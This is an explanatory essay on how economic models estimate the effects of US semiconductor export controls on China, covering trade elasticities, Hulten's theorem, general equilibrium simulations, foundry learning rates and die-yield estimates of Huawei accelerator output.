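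The Armington formula explains the small loss. If other suppliers' prices stay the same, losing a supplier with a share s of the market multiplies the average price of the product by (1 − s)^(−1/(θ−1)). If the elasticity θ is 8.56, losing a supplier with 10% of the market raises the average price by 1.4%. American companies sell only a modest part of the electronics that Chinese factories use, so cutting off their sales causes only a small loss in the model.

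For AI accelerators, by contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, as Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) note in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*. Losing a supplier with 95% of the market raises the average price by 49% if the elasticity is 8.56, and twentyfold if it is 2. The narrower the product category, the larger the lost share and the more the answer depends on the elasticity, so using broad categories hides both problems.

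Modellers can also represent a control as a tariff equivalent, the rise in trade costs that would cut trade by the same amount. With an elasticity of substitution of 6, a 20% rise in costs cuts the value of trade by about 60%, since 1.2⁻⁵ is 0.40. A 90% cut takes a 58% rise in costs if the elasticity is 6, but a 900% rise if it is 2. An analyst who sees Chinese imports of some machine fall by 90% therefore cannot tell from that alone how much buyers lose.

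Unlike a tariff, a ban raises no revenue. If an exporting country taxes its chips, Chinese buyers pay more and that country's government keeps the revenue. A ban removes products from sale, so buyers lose whatever was special about them. Capturing that loss requires a model that represents separate products, or varieties, within an industry.

### What the elasticity does

The effect of the elasticity is easiest to see with a single producer. Suppose a data centre company spends 20% of its costs on accelerators, and a control cuts its supply to a fraction q of what it was, while its other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, its output becomes

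output = [0.8 + 0.2 × q^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as a fraction of the old output. At σ = 1 the formula breaks down and its limit, q^0.2, takes its place. Economists call that case Cobb–Douglas production. As σ approaches 0 the formula turns into the scarcest-input rule. The table shows the effect of a mild shortage and a severe one. The last column gives the share of costs that would go to accelerators if their price rose until demand matched the reduced supply.

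| Elasticity | Output lost, supply cut 5% | Output lost, supply cut 90% | Accelerators' cost share after the 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 64% | 71% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.0% | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 25% | 7% |

The elasticity of substitution hardly matters for a 5% shortage, but in a 90% shortage output falls by nearly two thirds if the elasticity is 0.5 and by a quarter if it is 2. The response to a mild shortage is therefore almost no guide to the response to a severe one, which is what the controls aim to cause. Even with perfect substitution, output would fall by 18%, because the other inputs are fixed and the missing accelerators were 18% of everything the company used.

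The elasticity of substitution for accelerators depends on the time horizon and on what counts as output. Within a month it is close to zero, because a data centre can't replace missing accelerators with more electricity or engineers. Over two or three years it rises, because the company can buy Huawei chips, rewrite its software or design smaller models. The company might replace Nvidia chips quite easily for answering users' questions but only with great difficulty for training a leading model. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 gave economists a rare test of calculations that rely on such elasticities, though substitutes for gas have had many more decades to develop than substitutes for AI chips.

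### Small shocks and large ones

A result from 1978 seems to make all this detail unnecessary. Charles Hulten's theorem concerns efficient economies, in which every input costs what its last unit is worth. It states that a small change in one producer's productivity changes the whole economy's output by that producer's sales as a share of GDP:

% change in total output ≈ (producer's sales / GDP) × % change in its productivity

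The same calculation applies to a cut in the supply of an input, with spending on the input in place of sales. By this reasoning, an analyst could estimate the damage from a chip ban by multiplying spending on chips by the size of the cut, without knowing who supplies whom or how easily other inputs can replace chips.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's theorem can be badly wrong for large shocks. The theorem uses the ratio of a firm's or industry's sales to GDP to estimate how a shock to it affects the whole economy, but this is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small shocks. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem predicts that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage to the economy. But shoppers can go to another store, while most businesses stop without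 power.

Large shocks change sales shares. In the table, accelerators start at 20% of costs. At an elasticity of 0.5, their share rises to 71% as they grow scarce, so each further accelerator lost does more damage than the one before. Hulten's formula holds the share at 20%. Applied in logarithms, it gives a loss of 37%, the same as the Cobb–Douglas row, because Cobb–Douglas is the special case in which shares never change.

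Baqaee and Farhi's correction adds a second-order term for the change in the share. When an analyst can observe the share before and after a shock, the correction amounts to using the average of the two values. For the elasticity of 0.5, the average of 20% and 71% is about 46%, and the corrected formula gives a loss of 65%, compared with a true loss of 64%. When Baqaee and Farhi applied the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss of world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%, which implies that crude oil's sales roughly quadrupled as a share of world output.

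If the controls make accelerators scarce and the elasticity is below 1, Chinese AI companies should spend a growing share of their budgets on accelerators. Researchers could look for this increase, but they would need to estimate what the share would have been without the controls, because AI companies everywhere have been spending more on accelerators.

Baqaee and Farhi also distinguish between losing a firm and losing an industry. The empirical studies they cite find that elasticities of substitution between inputs from different industries are well below 1 in the short run and sometimes close to zero, but firms within an industry can replace each other fairly easily. Losing one firm therefore tends to do less damage than Hulten's formula implies, and losing an industry tends to do more. Much of the disagreement about the chip controls is over which kind of loss they cause. If Huawei's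 accelerators can do most of what Nvidia's do, and Huawei can make enough of them, the ban amounts to losing a firm. If Huawei cannot get the memory and logic dies, China has lost most of an industry's output.

### A model with two grades of chip

Michael Funke and Adrian Wende built a model of the October 2022 export controls soon after the rules came out, and summarised the results in *Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict* (2023). The model has three regions: the United States, China and the rest of the world. Each has up to five industries, which make cutting-edge chips, lower-grade chips, other intermediate goods, low-tech final goods and high-tech final goods.

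In the model, varieties of lower-grade chips are close substitutes for each other, but varieties of cutting-edge chips are not. Outside the chip industries, firms differ in productivity, only the most productive export, and the least productive close when conditions worsen. The model runs quarter by quarter, so it gives a path over time, not only a before-and-after comparison.

Funke and Wende represent the controls as bans on a percentage of the chip varieties that China could otherwise buy. They ran four cases:

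- The United States alone bans 50% of its varieties. Chinese GDP falls by about 0.3%.
- The United States alone bans 80%. Chinese GDP falls by just over 0.6%.
- The United States and the rest of the world together ban 80% of cutting-edge varieties. Chinese GDP falls by almost 1.1% in the following year.
- The United States bans 80% and the rest of the world puts a 400% tax on its chip exports to China. The loss is about the same as under the joint ban.

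The 400% tax makes chips five times as expensive, so a fixed budget buys 80% fewer. In the model, the tax leaves every foreign variety on sale but sends Chinese money abroad as tax revenue, while the ban cuts China off from those varieties. The two harms are roughly equal. Funke and Wende had the other countries impose the tax because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The loss doubles between the first two cases although the ban covers only 60% more varieties, as expected when each lost variety is harder to replace than the last. Adding the other exporting countries to the ban almost doubles the loss again, since Chinese buyers can no longer turn to them. The real controls fall between the unilateral and joint cases because they reach only some foreign-made goods.

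American chipmakers lose revenue under the bans. American makers of high-tech goods gain, because chips that can't be sold to China become cheaper at home. Chinese high-tech manufacturing shrinks, while China's lower-grade chipmakers earn more as their customers switch to simpler chips. More of these chipmakers start to export, but their total export revenue falls, so their gain comes from the Chinese market. Funke and Wende conclude that the restrictions could strengthen China's chip industry.

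That conclusion applies less well to arguments about AI, because the model assumes that a Chinese buyer who can't get a cutting-edge chip will buy several lower-grade ones or some other input. That works for a car or a washing machine but much less well for an AI accelerator, as the spread between the elasticities in the table suggests. The simulation also leaves out any later effect of higher sales of lower-grade chips, which may well give Chinese companies money and experience that help them make better ones.

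The choice of 50% and 80% is a rough allowance for uncertain enforcement. Funke and Wende report that BIS denied 0.5% of licence applications for software and technology exports to China in 2020 and 53% in 2021. But a percentage of varieties is hard to match to the rules, which ban only a few chip models that account for a large share of computing power and a small share of products. A ban on 80% of all cutting-edge varieties would also cover processors for phones and laptops, most of which BIS does not restrict. The 1.1% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the chip rules' cost to China's whole economy, and it does not measure their effect on Chinese AI companies.

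### Adding technology transfer

Trade in advanced goods can also spread knowledge, because engineers learn from the machines and components they buy. Most CGE models leave this out. Cheong and colleagues argue that standard CGE models also tend to understate the effects of policy, because the conditions that rebalance every market damp the shock. They add technology spillovers to a widely used model from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), with seven regions and ten industries. How much a country learns depends on how much knowledge its imports carry, how well it can absorb that knowledge and how similar its industries are to the exporter's. The model still groups semiconductors with other products under "electric, electrical sectors".

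Jinji and Ozawa (2024), in *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China on Trade and Welfare*, use a general equilibrium trade model that covers 89 countries with data for 2016. Each country has a stock of technology that others can use at the same time, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how open country j is to the technology of country i. This lets Jinji and Ozawa restrict trade and technology separately. Their severe case raises trade costs between the United States and China by 20% and cuts openness to each other's technology by 80%, in both directions.

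| Restriction between the United States and China | China's loss of welfare | US loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Technology only | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| Trade only | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| Both | 0.41% | 0.41% |

In the model, losing access to each other's technology hurts the United States more than China because of the calibration. Jinji and Ozawa measure how much a country's industry relies on this shared technology by its payments for foreign direct investment relative to its capital stock. That gives technology a weight of 0.062 in American production and 0.006 in Chinese production. Because the Chinese weight is so small, an 80% cut in access to all technology would lower Chinese output by only about 1% before capital and prices adjusted (0.2 to the power 0.0062 is 0.99). In the full simulation, China's output of the restricted goods falls by 0.08%.

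Payments on investment are a poor measure of what a Chinese chip factory learns from an American etching machine or from American engineers. Jinji and Ozawa's restricted sector is also very broad. It includes medicines, cars, ships and aircraft as well as electronics, and accounts for 43% of all trade in their data. They chose the 20% rise in trade costs to match estimates of a general split between rival trading blocs. Their results describe a broad split in trade in which China restricts its own exports too. Japan's welfare rises slightly, by 0.10%.

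Ma and colleagues make technology depend on trade more directly. In their model, the knowledge a Chinese industry receives from a foreign supplier is proportional to that supplier's share of the industry's purchases, raised to a power. They estimated that power at between 0.3 and 0.5, using patent citations across countries from 1996 to 2019 to measure who learned from whom. To isolate the effect of trade, they used changes in trade that had outside causes, such as better aircraft, which cut transport costs most for countries far apart by sea. At a power of 0.4, a 90% fall in the American share of an industry's purchases cuts the knowledge it receives from the United States by 60%.

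They then raised the cost of American exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to China. Chinese companies respond by doing more research in these industries, since they face less competition. The extra research doesn't make up for the lost knowledge, so China's technology in these industries ends up less advanced. American companies sell less and do less research. China's real income falls by 0.39% and that of the United States by 0.06%.

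This structure is more useful than a model with fixed technology for estimating how far the controls slow China. It includes both the main argument for the controls, that they keep knowledge from China, and the main argument against them, that they encourage Chinese research and reduce American research. The balance between these effects depends on estimated parameters rather than an assumption. The largest weakness here is the use of patent citations, which miss much of what matters in chipmaking, such as the know-how of running a production line. On the model's long-run growth path, technology also grows at the same rate in every country, so a control can leave China at a permanently lower level of technology, but the model does not predict when any country would catch up.

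Estimated losses depend much more on how knowledge spreads in the model than on most other details. Ma and colleagues also simulated the 2025 American tariffs with Chinese retaliation, and found that China's real income falls by 1.34% in the full model, by 0.28% if knowledge doesn't spread through trade, and by 0.22% if technology is fixed. In an earlier model by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, which Jinji and Ozawa discuss, a split between eastern and western blocs lowers welfare by up to 12%, but the loss is small if the model leaves out the spread of knowledge. This assumption is the first thing to check when two estimates of decoupling differ.

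### A forecast and an industry calculation

Some widely quoted figures come from outside this academic literature. Oxford Economics' *Implications of US semiconductor export controls for China* (2023) estimated the loss at about 0.05% of Chinese GDP in 2023 and up to a cumulative 0.8% over 2024–26. The damage comes late because companies first use up their stockpiles, temporary waivers for foreign chipmakers were due to expire, and industry needs more advanced chips over time. After reviewing the spending plans of companies and the Chinese government, the consultancy judged that the planned investment would not fully offset the loss.

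The forecast period is almost over, but nobody can check the forecast against China's actual growth. The predicted effect totals 0.8% over three years, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. An analyst would have to separate it from the effect of the fall in the property market, which Oxford Economics itself thought was much more important to Chinese growth.

ITIF's 2025 economic model of what decoupling would cost American chipmakers is not a general equilibrium model, because it holds prices fixed. It starts from the $77 billion of chips that American companies sold in China in 2024 and removes all, half, a quarter or a tenth of those sales. American research spending falls by 17.7 cents for each dollar of lost sales, so full decoupling cuts it by about $14 billion a year.

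ITIF also assumes that companies from other countries take over all the sales American companies lose, in proportion to their existing shares of the world market. This implies that China buys as many chips as before, at the same prices. South Korean companies gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Chinese ones $9 billion. In logic chips, the category that includes accelerators, European companies gain almost $7 billion in sales, although no European company makes a rival to Nvidia's accelerators.

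That is a reasonable starting point for estimating the largest possible loss to American companies, because any sales they kept would reduce it. It can't show what China loses, since it sets that loss to zero. ITIF also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign suppliers from filling the gap. The lower research spending is a real concern, and Ma and colleagues find the same effect in their general equilibrium model, where companies choose how much research to do based on the size of their market.

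### Why a small GDP loss can go with a large loss of compute

Estimates of China's loss from chip or dual-use controls in these models range from 0.027% to 1.1% of income or GDP. The controls could still matter despite these small losses, because by Hulten's theorem the effect on GDP depends on how much of the economy the input makes up, and accelerators are a tiny part of China's economy.

Suppose China spends 0.2% of its GDP on imported accelerators (an invented figure) and an export control halves the number it gets. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, Chinese output falls by 0.14%. Companies save 0.10% of GDP by not buying the missing half, so the net loss to the country is 0.04%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the net loss is 0.10%. Either loss would be too small to notice in China's rounded growth statistics.

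Meanwhile, Chinese AI developers have lost half of their new accelerators, which could set them back by months. The GDP figure and the delay are both effects of the same event, but calculating one from the other requires knowing how much accelerators cost, how well other inputs can replace them, and who goes without them.

A control could also do visible damage to GDP and little to AI. If a ban on ordinary chips stopped Chinese car factories, output would fall sharply, while AI companies with large stocks of accelerators would carry on. Funke and Wende's simulated bans on cutting-edge chip varieties probably include a good deal of such damage, since high-tech manufacturing as a whole uses these chips.

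Hulten's theorem also depends on prices measuring value. If a better AI model is worth more to the Chinese military, or to other Chinese companies that copy it, than its developer can charge, the developer's spending on accelerators understates the country's loss. American policymakers restrict the chips because they believe something like this. Alekseev and Lin's recent *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* tries to include military value by adding military purchases and a contest between countries' armed forces to a general equilibrium model with many linked industries. According to Alekseev's summary, the best export tax in a simple two-country case balances a good's importance to military production against the distortion the tax would cause.

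In Ma and colleagues' model, the best policy for the United States depends on its aim. If it cares only about its own income, it should subsidise some exports to China, including information technology, because sales to a larger market fund more American research. If it also wants to lower China's income, it should tax those exports so heavily that they stop. The second policy still raises American income by 1.43%, because it includes tariffs on imports, and lowers China's by 1.05%.

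### What is missing for AI

None of these models has accelerators as a separate product or compute as an input. The closest categories are Funke and Wende's "cutting-edge semiconductors" and the electronics industries in the OECD tables. A modeller could add an AI industry by splitting existing ones, as input-output analysts have done for chips, but would then need the elasticity of substitution between accelerators and everything else that AI developers use. The elasticities now in use come from trade in ordinary products. When Ning and colleagues swapped one set for another in their tariff analysis, China's loss moved only from 0.131% to 0.136%, but this is a weak test of robustness because neither set was meant to describe a chip with one dominant supplier.

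The smooth formulas in trade models also don't fit the training of leading AI models well, because they treat a 10% cut in accelerators as a slightly smaller amount of the same service. A developer that needs 50,000 linked accelerators for a training run, and has 45,000, might train a smaller model, run the same job for longer or take chips away from its customers. Depending on that choice, the shortage shows up as a worse model, a later one or slower service. Economists can use elasticities to summarise the results of such choices after observing them, but not to predict them from trade data.

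Most of the models also don't track changes over time. Ning and colleagues compare one equilibrium with another and warn that their figures are probably a lower bound because they leave out effects such as delayed investment. Jinji and Ozawa compare two steady states. Funke and Wende follow the economy by quarter, but they track firms' revenue. None of these models includes the stock of accelerators in Chinese data centres. That stock depends on several years of past purchases, so a control that halves this year's purchases takes years to halve it.

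Evasion is missing too. A trade cost of 999 stops every chip at the border, but real buyers use smugglers, subsidiaries and rented overseas compute. A modeller can represent smuggling as a second route with a higher cost, and overseas rental as an import of services. This would be a sensible extension because general equilibrium models are good at showing how buyers shift between routes as costs change, but it would need estimates of how much each route costs and carries. Without them, the modeller has to guess a leakage rate, and the estimated loss of compute will mostly reflect that guess.

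Of the things these models omit, Chinese chipmakers' own progress is the hardest to add. Jinji and Ozawa fix each country's productivity, apart from the technology it shares with others. Ma and colleagues let research respond to market size, but only for whole industries. Neither model includes a foundry that makes poor chips at first, sells them because its customers have no choice, and improves with each batch. Whether a foundry improves fast enough to matter depends on individual companies, their costs and their customers, so economists have to estimate it from data on the chip industry.

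## Estimated models of competition and learning among chipmakers

Critics of the controls object that shutting a country out of a market builds up its own industry. A Chinese chip designer that loses access to TSMC has to order from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC then earns more, makes more wafers and improves sooner than it would in open competition with TSMC. If this effect is strong enough, a control that cuts China's supply of accelerators this year could raise it in later years.

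The same control also reduces what SMIC learns by limiting its contact with foreign toolmakers, customers and competitors. Whether controls speed up or slow down Chinese chipmaking depends on which effect is larger. Economists have built models of the foundry industry that include one or both effects.

### Learning by doing and spillovers

A new production line wastes many of the dies it makes. Engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers, so costs fall as a foundry's total past output grows. Economists call this learning by doing and usually write it as

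cost = base cost × H^(−b)

where H is the foundry's experience. Doubling H multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and economists call the resulting percentage fall the learning rate. When b is 0.36, each doubling cuts the cost by 22%.

A foundry may also learn from wafers that other foundries make. This is a spillover, and it enters experience at a discount:

H = 1 + own output of this generation + a × own output of other generations + m × foreign output of this generation

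A generation is a step in miniaturisation, which foundries name in nanometres. Each output is the total made so far. A Chinese foundry learns nothing from TSMC's wafers if m is 0, and as much as from its own if m is 1.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated b, a and m from 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of chip designers, covering 2004 to 2019. The designers reported how many wafers they ordered, what they paid and which country the wafers were made in. Their orders were about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for designers without factories. Because the survey does not name the foundry, the researchers treated each country as one company, which is roughly right for Taiwan (TSMC) and China (SMIC). They left out memory chips.

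The survey gives prices but not costs, so Goldberg and colleagues infer costs from a model of how foundries set prices. In the model, a foundry that expects to learn charges less at first, because each extra order lowers its later costs. They estimate that Taiwanese prices would have been about 9% higher, and Chinese prices about 5% higher, if foundries had ignored this effect. They adjust prices for this discount and the usual profit margin to get a cost for each country, generation and quarter. The learning rate they estimate from those costs depends heavily on which kinds of learning they include.

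| Sources of learning in the model | Learning rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same generation | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Plus own output of other generations | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Plus foreign output of the same generation | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The estimated learning rate is higher when the model includes spillovers because they help explain latecomers' prices. China entered the market for 90-nanometre wafers at a much lower price than the two leaders, Taiwan and Japan, and its price then fell slowly. The slow fall looks like slow learning unless the model includes spillovers, in which case the low starting price reflects what China had already learned from the leaders. The full model's estimate of 22.3% is within the 20–30% range of earlier estimates for memory chips, and it barely changes under other assumptions about how foundries compete.

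In the full model m is 0.14, so a foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers as any one foundry, so they probably add more to a typical foundry's experience than its own output does.

The low entry price could also be due to the Chinese government subsidising the first years of production. The model allows for a constant subsidy but not a temporary one. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they point out that other latecomers also entered at low prices. The estimate of m is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.25.

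### What a cut-off foundry loses

Goldberg and colleagues' equations give a sense of the trade-off for a country that loses its foreign contacts, although the team has not simulated such a case. In an example with invented output figures, a Chinese foundry is about to start on a new generation. It has made 10 million wafers of older generations, and foreign foundries have made 20 million of the new one. With spillovers, the Chinese foundry starts with experience equivalent to making 4.6 million wafers (0.18 × 10 million plus 0.14 × 20 million). Without them, it starts with 1.8 million, and its costs are about 40% higher.

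The foundry must make 2.8 million wafers of the new generation itself to close that gap, or 0.5 million or 5 million at the two ends of the interval for m. A captive home market therefore speeds up the foundry's learning only if it adds more than about one home wafer for every seven foreign wafers whose spillovers the foundry loses.

The foundry also needs machines to make those wafers. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Chinese foundries more orders to learn from, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many of those orders they can fill. An estimate that treats the two controls as one policy can miss these opposing effects.

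The example's assumption that a cut-off country loses every spillover is too strong. The survey does not show how knowledge crosses borders, but Goldberg and colleagues suggest several routes: toolmakers such as ASML that work with many foundries, chip designers that order in several countries, foreign investment, technology licences, and engineers who change employers. American controls restrict access to advanced machines and the work of American staff, but they do not stop SMIC from hiring an engineer in Taiwan. A Chinese designer cut off from TSMC may even bring SMIC some of what it learned there.

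The historical evidence better supports the other side of the argument. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of Taiwan and South Korea, which had better access to that technology as American allies. But neither of those countries had a home market nearly as large as China's, so their experience provides little evidence of how far captive demand can make up for lost knowledge.

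### The race to the next generation

Learning by doing lowers the cost of chips that a foundry can already make, but moving to a smaller generation takes research. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models the race among foundries to make that move. Since 2003, more than 90% of foundries' upgrades have advanced them by a single generation, so firms in the model move up one generation at a time. SMIC, one of the exceptions, skipped from 28 to 14 nanometres and then to 7, though with little capacity at 14 or 7.

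In this step-by-step model, the cost of a unit of research effort is

c = c₀ × 1.288ⁿ × λ

where n is the generation the firm is trying to reach, so research gets 29% dearer with each step. For the leader λ is 1. For followers it is lower, because they benefit from what the leader has already found out. A foundry that puts in effort d succeeds with probability d/(1 + d). If success would raise the present value of its future profits by V, it chooses d to maximise

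V × d/(1 + d) − c × d

The solution is d = √(V/c) − 1, or zero if V is less than c, where d is research effort, V is the reward and c is the cost of research. Effort depends only on the ratio of V to c, so a restriction slows a follower if it raises the cost of research by a larger factor than it raises the reward.

Miao estimated λ from the upgrades of five foundries between 2010 and 2023. The more often followers catch up, the lower λ must be. The estimate is 0.22, which means followers pay 22% of what the leader pays for a unit of research effort at the same generation. The 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 92%, because few firms upgraded in those years.

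Miao simulates a subsidy condition rather than an export control. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 bars foundries that receive its subsidies from expanding in China. The simulation starts in early 2024, with TSMC and Samsung at 3 nanometres and SMIC at 7. TSMC and Samsung cannot build factories in China, and SMIC's research cost rises by a factor of k because it learns less from them.

In any quarter, trade may break down, and each region must then rely on factories on its own soil. Without the restriction, TSMC and Samsung have factories in China as insurance, so SMIC gains little by upgrading and hardly tries. With it, SMIC has the Chinese market to itself whenever trade stops. Its response depends on how likely that is:

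- If a breakdown is unlikely, SMIC advances little, even if it keeps all its spillovers.
- If the chance is 20%, the restriction raises SMIC's reward for its next upgrade by 113%. The restriction then weakens SMIC's incentive only if k is above 2.13, which would take its share of the leader's research cost from 22% to 47%.
- If a breakdown is certain, k must be at least 3, taking the share to 66%, to halt SMIC's progress.

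For AI chips, the last case is closest to the present, since a denied licence affects a Chinese buyer in the same way as a trade breakdown. Miao notes that the chip controls and the ban on making Huawei's designs raise the risk for China. Taken at face value, this supports the critics, because the loss of knowledge would have to be very large to outweigh the captured market.

Two features of the model push it toward that result, though. Its foundries can buy as many machines as they want, of any generation, whereas the actual controls restrict advanced tools. Industry insiders told Miao that each new generation depends on better equipment. A foundry without that equipment pays more for research and earns less from success, and both effects lower the ratio of V to c.

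The model also leaves out Chinese subsidies and assumes that SMIC seeks only profit. Two other foundries, GlobalFoundries and UMC, gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 for commercial reasons, and in the model SMIC would do much the same without the restriction. But China had set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2014, before the controls. If the state would have paid SMIC to keep going without the restriction, then the restriction explains less of SMIC's progress than the simulation implies.

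The wide interval for λ supports the critics' case. Removing every spillover raises a follower's cost share to 100%, so k cannot exceed 1/λ unless something else, such as a shortage of tools, raises costs further. This ceiling is about 4.5 when λ is 0.22, well above the thresholds, but only 1.09 when λ is 0.92. At the higher value, blocking knowledge could hardly slow SMIC, and any substantial slowdown would have to come from equipment controls.

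### Orders that change hands

The number of orders SMIC would win in open competition matters for both arguments. Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing* estimates a model of this kind of competition, using 11,927 wafer orders from the same survey that Goldberg and colleagues used and quarterly records of every chip factory in the world. The data end in 2015. In the model, a chip designer asks every manufacturer with spare capacity for a bid. The best bid wins, and the winner charges roughly what the job would have cost the runner-up.

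Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a TSMC factory in Taiwan makes a wafer for about 23% less than SMIC does in China, before allowing for the advantages of size. A Chinese customer saves about 8% by ordering in its own region, which leaves TSMC about 15% cheaper. That is a large gap in this market, because they estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 16 between wafers of the same generation from different countries. This implies that a foundry charging 10% more than an equally good rival sells only a fifth as much. A ban on TSMC's sales could therefore bring SMIC many orders it would otherwise lose.

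Zhuo and Tiew simulated a ban on TSMC selling mainland Chinese customers any chip within four generations of its most advanced one, which matches the distance between the 2022 export-control threshold and TSMC's best process at the time. Applied to 2004 to 2015, the ban lowers TSMC's profit by $6.1 billion, or about 8%. Chinese tax breaks for local factories cost it $3.4 billion on their own. Together the two policies cost it $9.0 billion, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because some Chinese customers would have left under either policy.

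These estimates measure what the ban costs TSMC, not what SMIC gains. The simulation bars only TSMC, so Chinese designers can turn to other foreign foundries, which the real controls also restrict. Costs in the model fall over time regardless of who makes the wafers, so a foundry that takes over TSMC's orders does not improve by filling them. In 2015, China's large subsidies had barely begun and there was little demand for AI accelerators.

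Zhuo and Tiew accept that higher volume lowers costs, but they argue that prices alone cannot separate learning from a fall in costs that would have happened anyway. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a 22% learning rate from the same survey by adding information on which countries entered each generation first. The reliability of their estimate therefore depends on whether they interpret the latecomers' low entry prices correctly.

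### Economies of scale

A simpler version of the self-reliance argument needs no learning, only an industry that becomes cheaper to run as it grows. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy along the Global Value Chains*, added this to a general equilibrium trade model with seven regions and 95 industries. In the model,

unit cost = input cost / L^ψ

where L is the number of workers in a country's industry. For most manufacturing industries ψ is about 0.1, so an industry that doubles in size cuts its costs by 7%. Unlike experience, this gain disappears if the industry shrinks again.

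Ju and colleagues asked how much China gains from a 5% subsidy to the industries in Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing. The subsidy raises China's real income by 0.134% before the first American tariffs of 2018 and by 0.135% after them. They correctly conclude that the tariffs gave China more reason to subsidise, but the difference is only a thousandth of a percentage point.

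Export restrictions have a larger effect in their two-country example, which uses illustrative numbers. When the technological leader can tax its high-tech exports as well as its imports, it sets the export tax at 48%, and the follower's best subsidy for its own high-tech industry rises from 10% to 14%. So a country that wants to maximise its income responds to export controls by subsidising its own industry more, as the critics say.

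The tariff results can easily be applied to chip controls with the wrong sign. An American tariff takes customers away from Chinese factories, and most of China's loss in the model comes from the resulting fall in the scale of its industries. A ban on American exports instead brings Chinese factories customers, though it also raises costs for those that used the banned goods as inputs. Costs in the model depend on the size of a country's own industry but not on foreign experience, so China has no foreign spillovers to lose, and the self-reliance effect looks stronger than it would if the model included them.

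### Which effect is larger

The estimates do not establish whether export controls slow or speed up a follower's progress, but they narrow down what the answer depends on: how much of that progress comes from foreign knowledge, how much of that knowledge the controls block, how many orders the home market adds, and whether the foundry can get the machines to fill them. The first is the hardest to pin down, since Goldberg and colleagues and Miao both report intervals that run from weak to strong spillovers. The last may matter most. If SMIC could buy every tool it wanted, a ban on foreign AI chips would probably speed up its progress, but with tight limits on tools, most of the extra orders have to wait.

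Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, Chinese AI developers may have less compute for a long time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without controls they would get 1 million accelerators a year, mostly imported, growing by 30% a year. With controls, they get only the 200,000 that Chinese companies make, but this output grows by 60% a year because the home market is captive. Annual supply then takes almost eight years to reach the level it would have had without controls, and installed compute takes longer. A critic of the controls could therefore be right about the long run but wrong about the next five years, which matter most to anyone who expects AI to advance quickly.

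These models predict the cost of a wafer, the generation a foundry reaches, TSMC's profit or a country's income, and none predicts compute or AI capability. Goldberg et al. and Miao also leave out memory chips, so their results apply to logic dies at most. Extra logic dies add no accelerators while high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest input.

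## Component-by-component accounts of China's AI compute

Analysts of the chip industry estimate China's AI compute from the number of logic dies Chinese foundries can make and the number of HBM stacks Chinese companies can get. Whichever runs out first limits how many accelerators can be built, and the analysts convert that number into H100-equivalents. This is in effect a Leontief model measured in dies and memory stacks instead of dollars. Unlike the trade models, it has accelerators as a separate product and gives its result in units of computing.

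### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The calculation starts with machines, because a factory's lithography, etching and deposition tools set the number of silicon wafers it can finish in a month. The analyst estimates that number, assigns a share of it to AI chips, and multiplies:

good dies = wafers × dies that fit on a wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area.

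In its 2026 model of Huawei's output, the research group Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. An 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%. These yields imply about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that figure to Huawei's two latest accelerators, the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950, which each have two logic dies.

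| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 6 | 13 |

The 70% figure is illustrative, and real yields may well be higher because chipmakers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. The comparison between the two chips is more reliable than either column alone. By shrinking the dies, Huawei gets more than three times as many accelerators and about twice the computing power from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950's.

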